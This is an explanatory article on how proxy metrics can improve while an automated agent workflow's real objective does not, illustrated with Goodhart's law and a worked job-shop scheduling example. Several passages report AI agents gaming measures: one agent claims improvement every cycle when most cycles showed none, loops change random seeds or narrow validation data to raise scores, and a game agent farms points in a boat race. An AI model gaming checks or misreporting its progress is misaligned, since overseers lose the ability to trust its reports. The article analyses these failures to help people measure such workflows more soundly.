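# Proxy progress metrics and the primary objective in automated agent workflows

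## Proxy metrics, primary objectives and automated agent workflows

An *agent workflow* is a process in which AI models repeatedly plan and act with software tools, with little human intervention. Engineers use such workflows to tune machine-learning models, repair code, draw up schedules and run experiments. The *primary objective* is the result the user wants from the workflow, stated in measurable terms, such as finishing a factory's day earlier or training a model in less time. Most workflows track a *proxy metric*, a quantity that stands in for the primary objective because it is easier or faster to measure, or can be measured more often. Examples include the number of rules that a draft schedule still breaks and the score on a small test. A proxy can improve for many rounds while the objective does not, and the workflow's log will look much the same as if both had improved.

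Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that in most real applications, even the primary objective a developer writes down is only a proxy for the developer's intent, because high-level goals are hard to state exactly in formal terms. For example, a plant manager who asks for a shorter schedule may also want one that still works if a machine breaks down, and may not think to mention it. The gap between intent and the stated objective can't be plotted, so it is harder to study than the gap between the stated objective and its proxy metric, which are both numbers.

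### One cycle

A *cycle* is one round of a workflow, from proposing a change to deciding whether to keep it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes each step of the cycle used by a single language model that worked for about ten weeks on designing an image-recognition network. The agent starts each cycle by reading its research log. It proposes one change, with a written reason, edits the code and checks that the new version stays within its limits on size and computing time. It then records the plan in the log, submits a training run to a shared computing cluster and stops. When the run ends, the agent takes the main metric from the training output and records it beside that of the best version so far, the "champion". If the new figure is better, the agent commits the change to version control and the new version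 becomes the champion. Otherwise, it reverts the change.

The *gate* is the rule or evaluator that decides whether a change stays. In this workflow it is a comparison of two numbers, while in others it is a set of software tests, a second AI model or the agent's own opinion. The *transcript* is the record of what the agent wrote, ran and saw.

The same loop became widely known in March 2026 through Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. His "autoresearch" agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). The agent had one file to edit, one metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns the pattern into a recipe and says that committing the improvements and rolling back the rest "ensures the codebase only moves forward".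 This applies only to the metric, because the loop compares nothing but readings of it. Whether anything else improves depends on how it is related to the metric.

The choice of metric also affects what the agent tries next. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that a commit-or-discard rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, because it accepts any change that improves the metric and rejects any change that worsens it, even one that might have led to something better. Their agent came to prefer small, safe ideas. They attribute most of that preference to the rule, and a smaller part to caution after bold ideas failed and a tendency to favor familiar papers. This was one run of one agent, so their account of how much each cause contributed is an interpretation. But the agent reads its log before each proposal, and the log records which changes were committed or discarded, so a badly chosen metric affects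 later proposals as well as the assessment of finished work.

It also matters who produces the number. A *self-report* is an agent's own statement about how far it has got or whether its change helped. It appears in the transcript after the run and often passes from there into the log or directly to the gate. An *external measurement* is a reading of the primary objective taken by a process that the agent neither writes to nor describes, such as a separate program that queries a sales database. It can feed the gate in every cycle or serve as an occasional check on the proxy. Proxy metrics can come from the agent or from an external process. In Safdar and Saadeldin's loop, the training program generates the figure, but the agent reads it, copies it into the log and makes the comparison, so an error in any of those steps would pass through the gate.

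Commercial platforms now sell ready-made parts of these workflows. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe two common features, one that reruns a prompt at fixed intervals and one that uses a separate small model to judge at every turn whether the agent has met a stated goal. The judge generally has access only to what the agent has put into the conversation. Park and Choi consider this enough when the transcript can show whether the goal has been met, such as whether a file exists. It is not enough when the evidence is in another system, because the judge can then assess only the agent's account of it.

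### Why workflows use proxies

Gating every cycle on the primary objective is often impractical. The median training run in Safdar and Saadeldin's programme took about two and a half hours, but the longest, a full-scale validation on the large ImageNet image collection, took about six days. The agent tested roughly one hundred ideas one at a time, which would have taken more than a year and a half at six days each. The programme instead began on small benchmarks, scaled up in stages, and used both a screening protocol and a validation protocol on ImageNet.

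Karpathy's small model was a proxy in the same sense. Training a toy network faster is of little use in itself, so the important question was whether the 20 changes would carry over to a bigger model. When Karpathy applied them to a larger, though still fairly small, model, its training time improved by 11%. We know the proxy worked only because the changes were also tested on the larger model. Karpathy says the method applies to any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network.

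Agent loops benefit from fast feedback. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports gains of 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59% on three model-training tasks, and concludes that such loops work when the environment owns the metric, each trial uses a limited amount of resources, and results come back soon enough to affect later proposals. A good proxy meets the last two conditions almost by definition, but an objective such as next quarter's revenue meets neither. Some objectives can't be measured until after deployment. For example, an agent that rewrites a website can complete dozens of cycles before the first visitor sees the result.

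Noise is a subtler obstacle. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran an unaltered financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria, a spread of twelve percentage points. Their improvement loop, at its default setting, kept any change that raised the pass rate by one point on a single run. It once kept a change after a gain of seven criteria, the same as the difference between two runs of the unaltered agent. With this much noise, one run per cycle is not enough to distinguish a modest improvement from luck, so a workflow needs either many repeated runs or a steadier metric.

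### Scheduling as the plain case

In scheduling, proxy metrics are easy to separate from the primary objective because a computer can calculate both exactly. *The Job Shop Problem*, part of the documentation for Google's optimisation software, describes the standard version. Each of several jobs is a sequence of tasks in a fixed order, and each task needs a particular machine for a known length of time. A schedule gives every task a start time. A task can start only after the previous task in its job has ended, a machine can work on only one task at a time, and a task must run to completion once started. Breaking one of these rules is a *constraint violation*, and a schedule that violates no hard constraints is *feasible*. The *makespan* is the time from the start of the first task to the end of the last, and the aim is to minimise it. The *optimality gap* is the percentage by which a solution's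 objective value, here the makespan, is worse than the best known value.

An agent that repairs a faulty draft schedule can measure progress by counting the violations after every edit, but that count can fall to zero without the work finishing any sooner. A usable schedule must have zero violations, and reaching zero is very easy. Google notes that one can always run all the tasks one after another, which takes as long as all the processing times added together. That schedule breaks no rules, but it leaves every machine except one idle at any moment.

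### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about measures and targets comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could control money growth if the demand for money was predictable. In the two years after the limits were lifted in 1971, broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of this growth to the new regime. Banks now competed for deposits and raised the interest they paid so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it.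 Each of these deposits added to the money total, but the Bank could learn nothing about spending from the increase.

Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the relationship that failed worst was nearly always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. In Britain, the relationship for the narrower measure, which the Bank had passed over, remained stable. Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted note by Goodhart, the footnote said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The parallel with agent workflows is close. Central banks wanted low inflation, their primary objective, and steered by money growth because they thought they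 could manage it.

The more familiar version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern observes that the audits examined the universities' provision for educating students more than the education itself, so they were already using a proxy. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it leaves out the words "tend to", which should be kept. In his note, Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Even the failed British measure kept some value, since it surged and fell in the early 1970s before inflation did the same. Later authors have divided the law into formal variants according to why the link between measure and goal breaks down.

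### Three failures under one name

People now cite Goodhart's law whenever a metric improves but nothing else does. This treats three faults as one, though each needs a different fix.

Sometimes a proxy has no bearing on the objective within the range that matters, even though it is measured correctly and nobody has gamed it. The remedy is to measure something else. For example, the number of violations in a schedule is irrelevant once the aim is a shorter makespan. Park and Choi describe a six-week deployment of a workflow that rewarded new analysis. The workflow passed every cycle it evaluated, while real-world outcomes stagnated.

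A second possibility is a weakened link, where the proxy once tracked the objective but selecting on the proxy has made it a poorer guide. The loop that Galeone and colleagues studied raised its agent's accuracy by 14 points on the questions used for development. On a *held-out test*, which the agent cannot see or tune against, the gain was 1.5 points (95% interval −5.3 to +7.2). Part of the difference arises because a gate that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects for luck as well as good changes, and the luck does not recur on new questions. When the same loop was set to cut costs instead, it reduced them to about a third of their starting level, and that saving held on the held-out questions. The study used only nine held-out questions and one agent, so the exact figures may not generalize. Selection can also favor changes that raise the score without improving the underlying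 capability. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the random seed and narrowing the validation data as examples from loops with a single score. The remedy is to measure the objective again on material that has not been used for selection, and to limit how much selection the workflow does between these measurements.

The line between an irrelevant proxy and a weakened link is not always clear. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. For someone trying to race, it probably did, more or less, because the targets lay along the route. I would therefore count this as a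 weakened link, but a reader who considers only the agent's behavior in the lagoon could fairly call the score irrelevant. Maier and colleagues draw a related distinction in model training between an objective that misstates the intent and the error from estimating even a well-stated objective on limited data, and they connect both to Goodhart's law.

Last, the reported number may be false. Park and Choi had an agent make changes over 54 cycles and measured the effect of each with simulated users that the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of the cycles. This does not require an intention to deceive. Nor is Goodhart's law needed to explain it, because an agent can misreport even an ideal metric. The remedy is an external measurement that the agent cannot reach.

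A workflow can have all of these faults at once, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a separate program that recounts the violations in a schedule will catch an agent that miscounts them, but it will not make the schedule finish any earlier.

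## How violation counts can fall while the makespan stays the same

The example in Google's scheduling documentation has three jobs and three machines. Job A needs machine 0 for 3 units of time, then machine 1 for 2, then machine 2 for 2. Job B needs machine 0 for 2, then machine 2 for 1, then machine 1 for 4. Job C needs machine 1 for 4, then machine 2 for 3. The shortest valid schedule takes 11 units. The table below shows a faulty draft, the same draft after three repairs, and an optimal schedule. Job A's tasks are labeled A1, A2 and A3, and the other jobs' tasks follow the same pattern.

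| Task | Machine | Length | Draft | After repairs | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| A3 | 2 | 2 | 5–7 | 7–9 | 9–11 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| B2 | 2 | 1 | 9–10 | 9–10 | 5–6 |
| B3 | 1 | 4 | 12–16 | 12–16 | 6–10 |
| C1 | 1 | 4 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| C2 | 2 | 3 | 4–7 | 4–7 | 6–9 |

The draft has four violations. A2 starts before A1 ends, A1 and B1 overlap on machine 0, C1 and A2 overlap on machine 1, and C2 and A3 overlap on machine 2. The last task, B3, ends at 16.

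Suppose an agent repairs the draft by moving one task per cycle. It first moves B1 to 3–5, which clears machine 0 and leaves three violations. Next it moves A2 to 4–6. This fixes the order of A1 and A2 and the overlap on machine 1, but it creates a new violation because A2 now ends after A3 starts, so the count drops only to two. Moving A3 to 7–9 removes both remaining violations.

After three cycles, the violation count has fallen from 4 to 0, but the makespan has stayed at 16. B3 is the only task that ends after time 10, and none of the repairs moved it. In a fourth cycle, the agent starts B3 at time 10, as soon as B2 ends, and the makespan falls to 14. This edit removes no violations, so a log that tracks only violations would show no progress in that cycle.

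### The critical path

Once B3 starts at 10, no task can start any earlier unless the order of tasks on some machine changes, because a chain of tasks runs from time 0 to time 14. C1 runs from 0 to 4. C2 has to wait for C1 because both belong to job C, A3 has to wait for C2 and B2 for A3 because all three need machine 2, and B3 has to wait for B2. Their lengths are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 4, which add up to 14. A chain like this, in which each task is held up by the one before it and the total length equals the makespan, is called a *critical path*. Improving other parts of the schedule can't make it finish earlier.

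The critical path also shows which changes could shorten the makespan. B2 takes only one unit, but it waits behind C2 and A3 on machine 2, and the four-unit B3 has to wait for B2. If B2 goes before A3 and every task starts as early as the new order allows, the makespan is 12. Moving B2 before C2 as well gives the optimal schedule in the table, with a makespan of 11.

Repairs can even lengthen a schedule. *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents for planning under disruption and gives an example with five jobs and three machines. The original schedule takes 19 time units, but one machine breaks down for 3 units. The agents first restore validity by delaying the affected tasks and everything that depends on them, which lengthens the schedule to 26 units. A separate step then reorders the queues at the machines and shortens the schedule to 22. The violation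 count would be zero for both the 26-unit and the 22-unit schedules.

### Lower bounds and the optimality gap

The simplest way to judge a schedule's makespan is to compare it with a *lower bound*, a time that no valid schedule can beat. Machine 1 has tasks of 2, 4 and 4 units and can do only one at a time, so no valid schedule can end before 10. Each job also has to run its tasks in sequence, but each of the three jobs takes only 7 units, so machine 1 gives the stronger bound.

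No schedule can reach the bound of 10. Machine 1 would have to run without a pause, and only job C can use it at time 0, so C1 goes first. If B3 came second, A2 would end at 10 and A3 at 12, so A2 has to run at 4–6 and B3 at 6–10. For A2 to start at 4, A1 has to go before B1 on machine 0. B1 then ends at 5 at the earliest, so B2 has to run at 5–6. C2 can't start before 4 and takes 3 units, so it can't finish before B2 starts. C2 and A3 therefore both have to run on machine 2 after time 6, and together they take 5 units, so the schedule can't end before 11.

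A program that returned the busiest machine's load as the makespan would report 10 for this problem, one unit less than the shortest possible makespan. The mistake is easy to miss because the two numbers are close on many job shops and equal on some.

The optimality gap for the repaired schedule is (16 − 11) / 11, or 45%. Starting B3 earlier cuts the makespan to 14 and the gap to 27%, and the schedule with a makespan of 12 has a gap of 9%. When the optimum of a large problem is unknown, researchers often measure the gap from the lower bound instead, which overstates the true gap. Here, the makespan of 14 is 40% above the bound but 27% above the optimum.

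### Why an invalid schedule has no meaningful makespan

The gaps above are all for valid schedules. The draft also has a makespan, but the plant couldn't run that schedule. If all eight tasks start at time 0, the makespan is 4, the length of the longest task. That is well below the optimum, but only because the schedule ignores nearly every rule. A falling makespan is therefore no better a sign of progress than a falling violation count if the agent is allowed to break rules along the way.

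Some published makespans are too low for any valid schedule of the distributed problem files. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) derived new lower bounds for a variant of the job shop in which two robots carry the work between machines. Eleven makespans in the earlier literature are below these bounds. On one problem, the published value is 153 and the bound is 167. Two of the eleven are even below the optimum for the same jobs without transport. Ten come from a single machine-learning method, whose results appeared without the schedules. The cause may be an error in the method or a different version of the data, but it is difficult to tell which without the schedules.

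The study avoids this problem in its own results by running every schedule through a checker that shares no code with the solvers. The checker also found that two published schedules for another problem, with plausible-looking makespans of 290 and 286, put a task on a machine that could not perform it.

### When fewer violations are real progress

The violation count is still useful. If the plant has no valid schedule at all, the third repair in the example is the most valuable of the four edits, because it turns a plan nobody can follow into one that works. The value of the two edits before it is less clear, because a schedule with two violations is as unusable as one with four, and the count doesn't measure how hard the remaining faults will be to fix. A workflow might clear ninety violations in an hour, but removing both of the last two might require rebuilding the schedule.

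The value of the first valid schedule depends on what the plant was using before. If the plant already had a valid schedule that ended at 16, the three repairs gained it nothing. But if a machine has since broken down, the old schedule may no longer be valid, in which case a new valid one is progress even if it takes longer.

### Two ways to combine the measures

Since a workflow needs both validity and speed, its gate usually combines them. One way is a *penalised objective*, which adds a charge for each violation:

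score = makespan + *w* × violations

Lower scores are better, and the weight *w* is the number of time units each violation adds to the score. With *w* = 10, the draft scores 56. The three repairs lower the score to 46, 36 and then 16, and starting B3 earlier lowers it to 14. On a chart, the score would improve rapidly and then level off, but 40 of the 42 points of improvement come from removing violations, and the makespan changes only in the final step.

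The other common method is a *feasibility-first rule*. Any valid schedule ranks above any invalid one. If both are invalid, the one with fewer violations ranks higher, and if both are valid, the shorter one does. This rule needs no weight, but it ignores makespan until the last violation is gone. If the agent had started B3 at 10 in the original draft, the makespan would have dropped to 14 but the count would have stayed at 4, so a gate that accepts only improvements under this rule would have rejected the edit. The rule would also have ranked both versions below a schedule that runs all eight tasks one after another, which is valid but takes 21 units.

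Both methods can stall after the makespan has reached 14. Suppose the gate still evaluates one moved task at a time and keeps only changes that improve the score. To finish sooner, B3 has to start before 10, but B2 doesn't end until 10. B2 can't start earlier because C2 and A3 fill machine 2 from 4 to 9. The agent could make room by moving A3 to run from 10 to 12, which breaks no rule, and then move B2 and B3 earlier to reach a valid schedule with a makespan of 12. But moving A3 doesn't reduce the makespan by itself, so the feasibility-first gate rejects the move and the workflow stays at 14, three units above the optimum.

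The penalised gate's behaviour depends on the weight. At *w* = 10 it also stays at 14, since even one violation adds more to the score than any available move can take off the makespan. At *w* = 3 the agent can start B3 at 6, before B2 has run. The makespan falls to 10 with one violation, for a score of 13, and the gate accepts the change. No single move improves on that score. Putting B3 back gives 14, and moving B2 to 5–6 corrects the order of job B but makes B2 overlap with C2, so the score stays at 13. The workflow ends up with a schedule that runs job B in the wrong order, and its log records a makespan that no valid schedule can reach.

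A better weight wouldn't solve this, because no single-task move produces a shorter valid schedule. If the agent instead swaps two neighboring tasks on a machine and recalculates every start time, it can shorten the makespan from 14 to 12 to 11 through the swaps described earlier. Every schedule along the way is valid, so the violation count would stay at zero and the gate could use the makespan alone.

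### What models do without tools

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) measures validity and quality separately for schedules that language models write directly. The benchmark has 1,132 problems from established collections, including job shops, project schedules, university timetables and nurse rosters. A program turns each problem into ordinary English, varying the wording, names and order of constraints. The model must reply with only a complete schedule, and may not call a solver or write code. A separate verifier then checks every hard constraint.

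Most of the replies were invalid. The best of the thirteen models, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of the problems, the runner-up for 29.5%, and the average was 15.2%. On job-shop problems, GPT-5.5 reached 98.1%, while seven of the models produced no valid schedules.

The wording affected these rates even though the underlying problem stayed the same. On a subset of 470 problems, GPT-5.5's rate was 84.0% with plain descriptions and 61.5% with all the variations. Changing only the order of the constraints shifted the violation rates of five models by more than random variation could explain. If an agent restates the problem to itself between cycles, its violation count could therefore change for reasons unrelated to its repairs.

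Valid outputs could still be far from optimal. On the plain subset, GPT-5.5's valid outputs had a median optimality gap of 4.3% and a mean gap of 747.1%. At least half were close to the best known value, but some were so poor that the average was more than eight times that value. On the full set, the median gap was 10.5% and the mean was 740.6%.

Sharma and Sharma pool the gaps for makespan problems with those for rosters and timetables, whose objective is a penalty score. When the best known penalty is small, a modest excess becomes a very large percentage. For example, all of Claude Haiku 4.5's valid outputs on the plain subset were nurse rosters, and their mean gap was 1,550%. GPT-5.5's low median gap doesn't show that its job-shop schedules were good. They made up only about a quarter of its valid outputs, so the median could have stayed low even if every one of them had run its tasks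 almost one at a time. Separate gaps for each type of problem would show how good the job-shop schedules were.

The benchmark is now a rather limited guide to what agents can do. Its strongest model dates from April 2026, each model ran at its default settings, and an agent in a real workflow would normally have a solver or at least a programming language. The benchmark's more lasting contribution is its evidence that validity rates are a poor measure of quality. On the plain versions of one set of nurse rosters, nine of the thirteen models had the same validity rate, 65.2%.

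### Adding a quality threshold

One simple remedy is to require both a valid schedule and a short makespan. *RAC* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted a job-shop schedule as a pass only if an independent checker found it valid and its makespan was at most 1.25 times the known optimum. In the three-job example, the limit would be 13.75, so the schedules with makespans of 16 and 14 would fail and the one with a makespan of 12 would pass. The agents never saw the optimum or the pass labels.

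The study tested a "relational agent contract", in which the agent decides on order and ordinary software works out the consequences. For scheduling, the agent submits a ranking of the jobs and up to eight rules, each requiring one task to end before another starts. A conventional scheduling program calculates all the start times. In the comparison condition, the agent wrote Python code that could either send the same kind of request to the same program or compute the start times itself. Nine models worked on thirty standard problems under both conditions. They had three attempts at each problem, and only the last counted.

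Direct requests passed 96.3% of the time and code passed 59.6%. On first attempts the difference was larger, 93.7% against 41.9%. The experiment measures how reliably a model can get a request to a capable tool without spoiling it, which matters in practice but is a different skill from scheduling. In a control with no model, Zheng and colleagues gave the scheduling program a fixed input, and it passed all 40 checks on twenty of the problems, so the program could meet the standard without any useful advice.

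The threshold is also too coarse to guide improvement. On one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempt had a makespan of 892 and its last reached the optimum of 890. Both count as passes, as would a schedule 24% above the optimum. The threshold can screen out poor schedules, but a workflow for shortening schedules still needs the makespan itself.

Models also have trouble writing code for job shops. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to write programs for pairs of problems that look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. One pair consisted of the job-shop makespan problem and the two-machine flow shop, in which every job visits the same two machines in the same order and a fast exact method exists. The researchers rewrote the problem statements to remove textbook cues, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every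 test case. On average, 28.6% of the job-shop programs passed, compared with 73.6% for the flow shop. The strongest models did much better on the job shop, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.4%.

Wrong answers and crashes accounted for 95.8% of failed job-shop test cases, and the rest ran out of time. Across the whole benchmark, one recurring fault was a shortcut method that passes small test cases but fails on harder ones. An agent that checks its scheduling program on a few toy problems could easily miss this fault.

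A makespan reported without a schedule is even weaker evidence. For part of their comparison, Chang and Gerng asked language models from 2025 and earlier to choose a standard optimisation method for each job shop and state the makespan they expected to achieve. These figures are forecasts, so nobody can check them for overlapping tasks. Chang and Gerng also note that when models do use a solver to produce a schedule, it is often invalid.

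### Fixing the makespan first

Agents that can write and run their own code can now do far more than these results suggest. In November 2026, Albrecht and colleagues reported that agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote scheduling software from scratch using only free tools. Their hardest job shop has 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 tasks. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, which is the lower bound on the makespan, and the best published schedule took 533,080.

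The most successful session began much like the example in this section. The agent quickly built a schedule with a makespan of 593,321, then wrote four programs to shorten it, the best of which reached only 592,865. After 42 minutes, it instead fixed a target makespan and looked for a schedule of that length with no machine conflicts.

To do this, the agent gave every task a window. If the target is *T* and a job's tasks add up to *L*, each task may start up to *T* − *L* units later than it would if the job never waited. In the small example, job C has a length of 7 and the target is 11, so C1 may start between 0 and 4 and C2 between 4 and 8. As long as every task stays in its window, the schedule can't exceed the target. The program also keeps each job's tasks in order, so the only rule it can break is the one against running two tasks on a machine at once. It shifts overlapping tasks until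 no overlap remains, then lowers the target by 1,000 and starts again.

The first version found a schedule of 540,999 in about a minute, and the session ended at 527,000 after 102 minutes and about $10 in model fees. With more computing power, the same program later reached 525,515, or 0.62% above the lower bound.

Removing conflicts was useful here because the makespan was already fixed at a target shorter than the best schedule so far. Removing the last conflict therefore gives a valid schedule no longer than that target. In the three-job example nothing limited the makespan, so the repairs could remove every violation and leave it at 16. Even with a fixed target, removing conflicts helps only if none remain. In a later campaign, another agent set the target at the lower bound. One run in 34 succeeded on each of two problems, but all 58 runs on a third and all 23 on a fourth failed to produce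 a shorter schedule, however many conflicts they removed.

The later campaign also found small idle gaps in the record schedules, an inefficiency much like the late start of B3. Starting every task as early as its place in the order allowed shortened five of the schedules by 126 to 229 units.

Across ten problems of this size, with half an hour on 16 processor cores, the agent's program ended on average 0.53% above the lower bound. On the same computer, two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, averaged 3.79% and 3.30% above it. The solvers ran with standard models and default settings, so an expert might have narrowed the difference. The problems also suited the agent's approach, because their machines are idle about 90% of the time, which makes conflicts relatively easy to avoid. Real factories are often less regular.

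Results on other problems were mixed. For job shops with transport robots, another agent-written program improved on the best valid published schedules for seven of ten problems where the robots were the bottleneck. On 21 problems where the machines were the bottleneck, an existing method based on CP Optimizer beat it 20 times and tied once. The program relied mainly on moves that reorganize the robots' routes, but in the schedules for these 21 problems the critical path ran entirely through the machines.

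## Why improving a proxy can leave the objective where it was

Better routes for the transport robots did little to improve schedules in which the machines were the bottleneck. Bottlenecks are one of several reasons why a proxy can improve when the objective does not. Some of these reasons would leave the objective flat, which wastes the money spent on improving the proxy, and others would make the objective worse.

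Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a metric and a goal. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high metric also selects for the noise in it. In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the optimiser's own intervention changes the relationship, and in the *adversarial* variant, a second agent with its own goals changes it. The mechanisms in this section correspond roughly to these four variants.

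| Mechanism | Variant | Effect on the objective | When it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Extremal, or none | Flat | The components compete for resources |
| Independent normal error | Regressional | Rises, ever more slowly | Never |
| Independent long-tailed error | Between regressional and extremal | Levels off, or rises and then sinks | Past a peak, but never below the unselected average |
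| Long-tailed error, worst for bad candidates | Extremal | Falls | Under strong selection |
| Route that bypasses the objective | Causal | Flat | The detour uses something the objective needs |
| Agent acting on the measure | Adversarial | Flat | The agent's actions have harmful side effects |

### Bottlenecks

The simplest case involves no noise and no misbehavior. Suppose the objective *G* is the smallest of several components:

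*G* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ)

If one agent in a research workflow can read 60 papers an hour, a second can check the claims of 15 and a third can summarize 40, the workflow completes 15 papers an hour. Raising the reading rate to 600 leaves the output at 15. Raising the checking rate to 25 increases the output to 25, but raising it to 100 increases the output only to 40, because writing summaries is then the slowest step. Makespan, the total time a workflow takes, is similarly determined by the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

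The checking rate is a perfect proxy between 15 and 40 but useless above 40. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime, a subtype of the extremal variant. The reading rate fits none of their four variants, because it never limited the output and so there was no relationship for optimisation to break.

Improving one component can reduce the workflow's output when components compete for resources. If the workflow speeds up reading by taking computing time from the checker, the output drops below 15. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a general result of this kind by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. When a proxy covers only some of the features that matter, optimising it can push the true objective arbitrarily low, provided that further increases in each feature bring smaller benefits and require giving up more of the others. *A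 Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must underinvest in the unmeasured ones.

### Selection on noise

A simple model shows how much of a winning score is luck. Let the proxy *M* be the objective plus an independent error:

*M* = *G* + error

If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected objective of a candidate with proxy score *m* is

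*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(error))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. They interpret it to mean that selection effort is split between the objective and the noise in proportion to their variances.

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates and the gate keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the error has the same variance as the objective, then in units of the objective's standard deviation, the proxy's standard deviation is √2 and the winner scores on average 3.55 above the mean. Half of that, 1.77, is a gain in the objective. If the error's standard deviation is three times the objective's, the proxy's is √10 and the winner scores on average 7.93 above the mean, but only a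 tenth of that, 0.79, is a gain in the objective.

| Error's standard deviation | Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

The noisier proxy improves more than twice as much, but the objective improves less than half as much. The objective still rises in every row. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, the objective would always increase with the proxy.

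The increase in the objective can be too small to notice. In the table, a hundredfold increase in candidates adds more than four units to the proxy but only about 0.4 to the objective. Progress also slows as a workflow nears its limit, because late candidates tend to differ little in true quality while the measurement error stays just as large. If the objective's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of the error's, the top-scoring of 100 candidates scores 2.52 on the proxy but gains a negligible 0.025 on the objective, both in units of the error's standard deviation.

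*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to overcome and suggests a Bayesian correction, which here means discounting high scores by the formula above. This makes the forecast of the gain realistic. But if every candidate's score is equally noisy, the discount multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same candidate still ranks first.

### Errors with long tails

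Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme, and the results change when very large errors are more common. Suppose the objective is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the gate accepts every candidate whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. A perfect candidate can pass with an error one unit smaller than a worthless candidate needs. How much this helps depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

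With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a perfect candidate is 7 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 2, and 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5. With exponential errors of mean 1, the perfect candidate is 2.7 times as likely to pass at both thresholds. If errors follow a *power law* in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −2.5, the perfect candidate's advantage shrinks from 5.7 times at a threshold of 2 to 1.7 times at 5. At a threshold of 100, the advantage almost disappears because nearly every candidate that passes has a very large error.

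In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how the distribution of the proxy's errors affects the objective. With exponential errors, the expected objective rises as selection gets stricter, then stays exactly constant. If the mean error is 1, it stops at 0.58, compared with 0.50 for candidates picked at random. If the mean error is 0.1, it reaches 0.90 once the gate keeps only the top 10%, and stricter selection adds nothing. With power-law errors, the expected objective rises, peaks and falls back to 0.50. They call the plateau a weak Goodhart's law and the decline a strong one.

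As long as the error is independent of the objective, a better candidate is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the candidates that pass can't be worse on average than an unselected group. Even in the strong form, excessive selection can therefore do no more than erase an earlier gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for objectives with no upper limit, assuming the proxy's error is independent of the objective. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the objective, very strong selection returns the expected objective to its unselected average. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected objective grows without limit as selection strengthens. They also examined two *reward models*, which are trained to score a language model's answers as a person would. Most of their tests pointed to light tails,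 which is mildly reassuring. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

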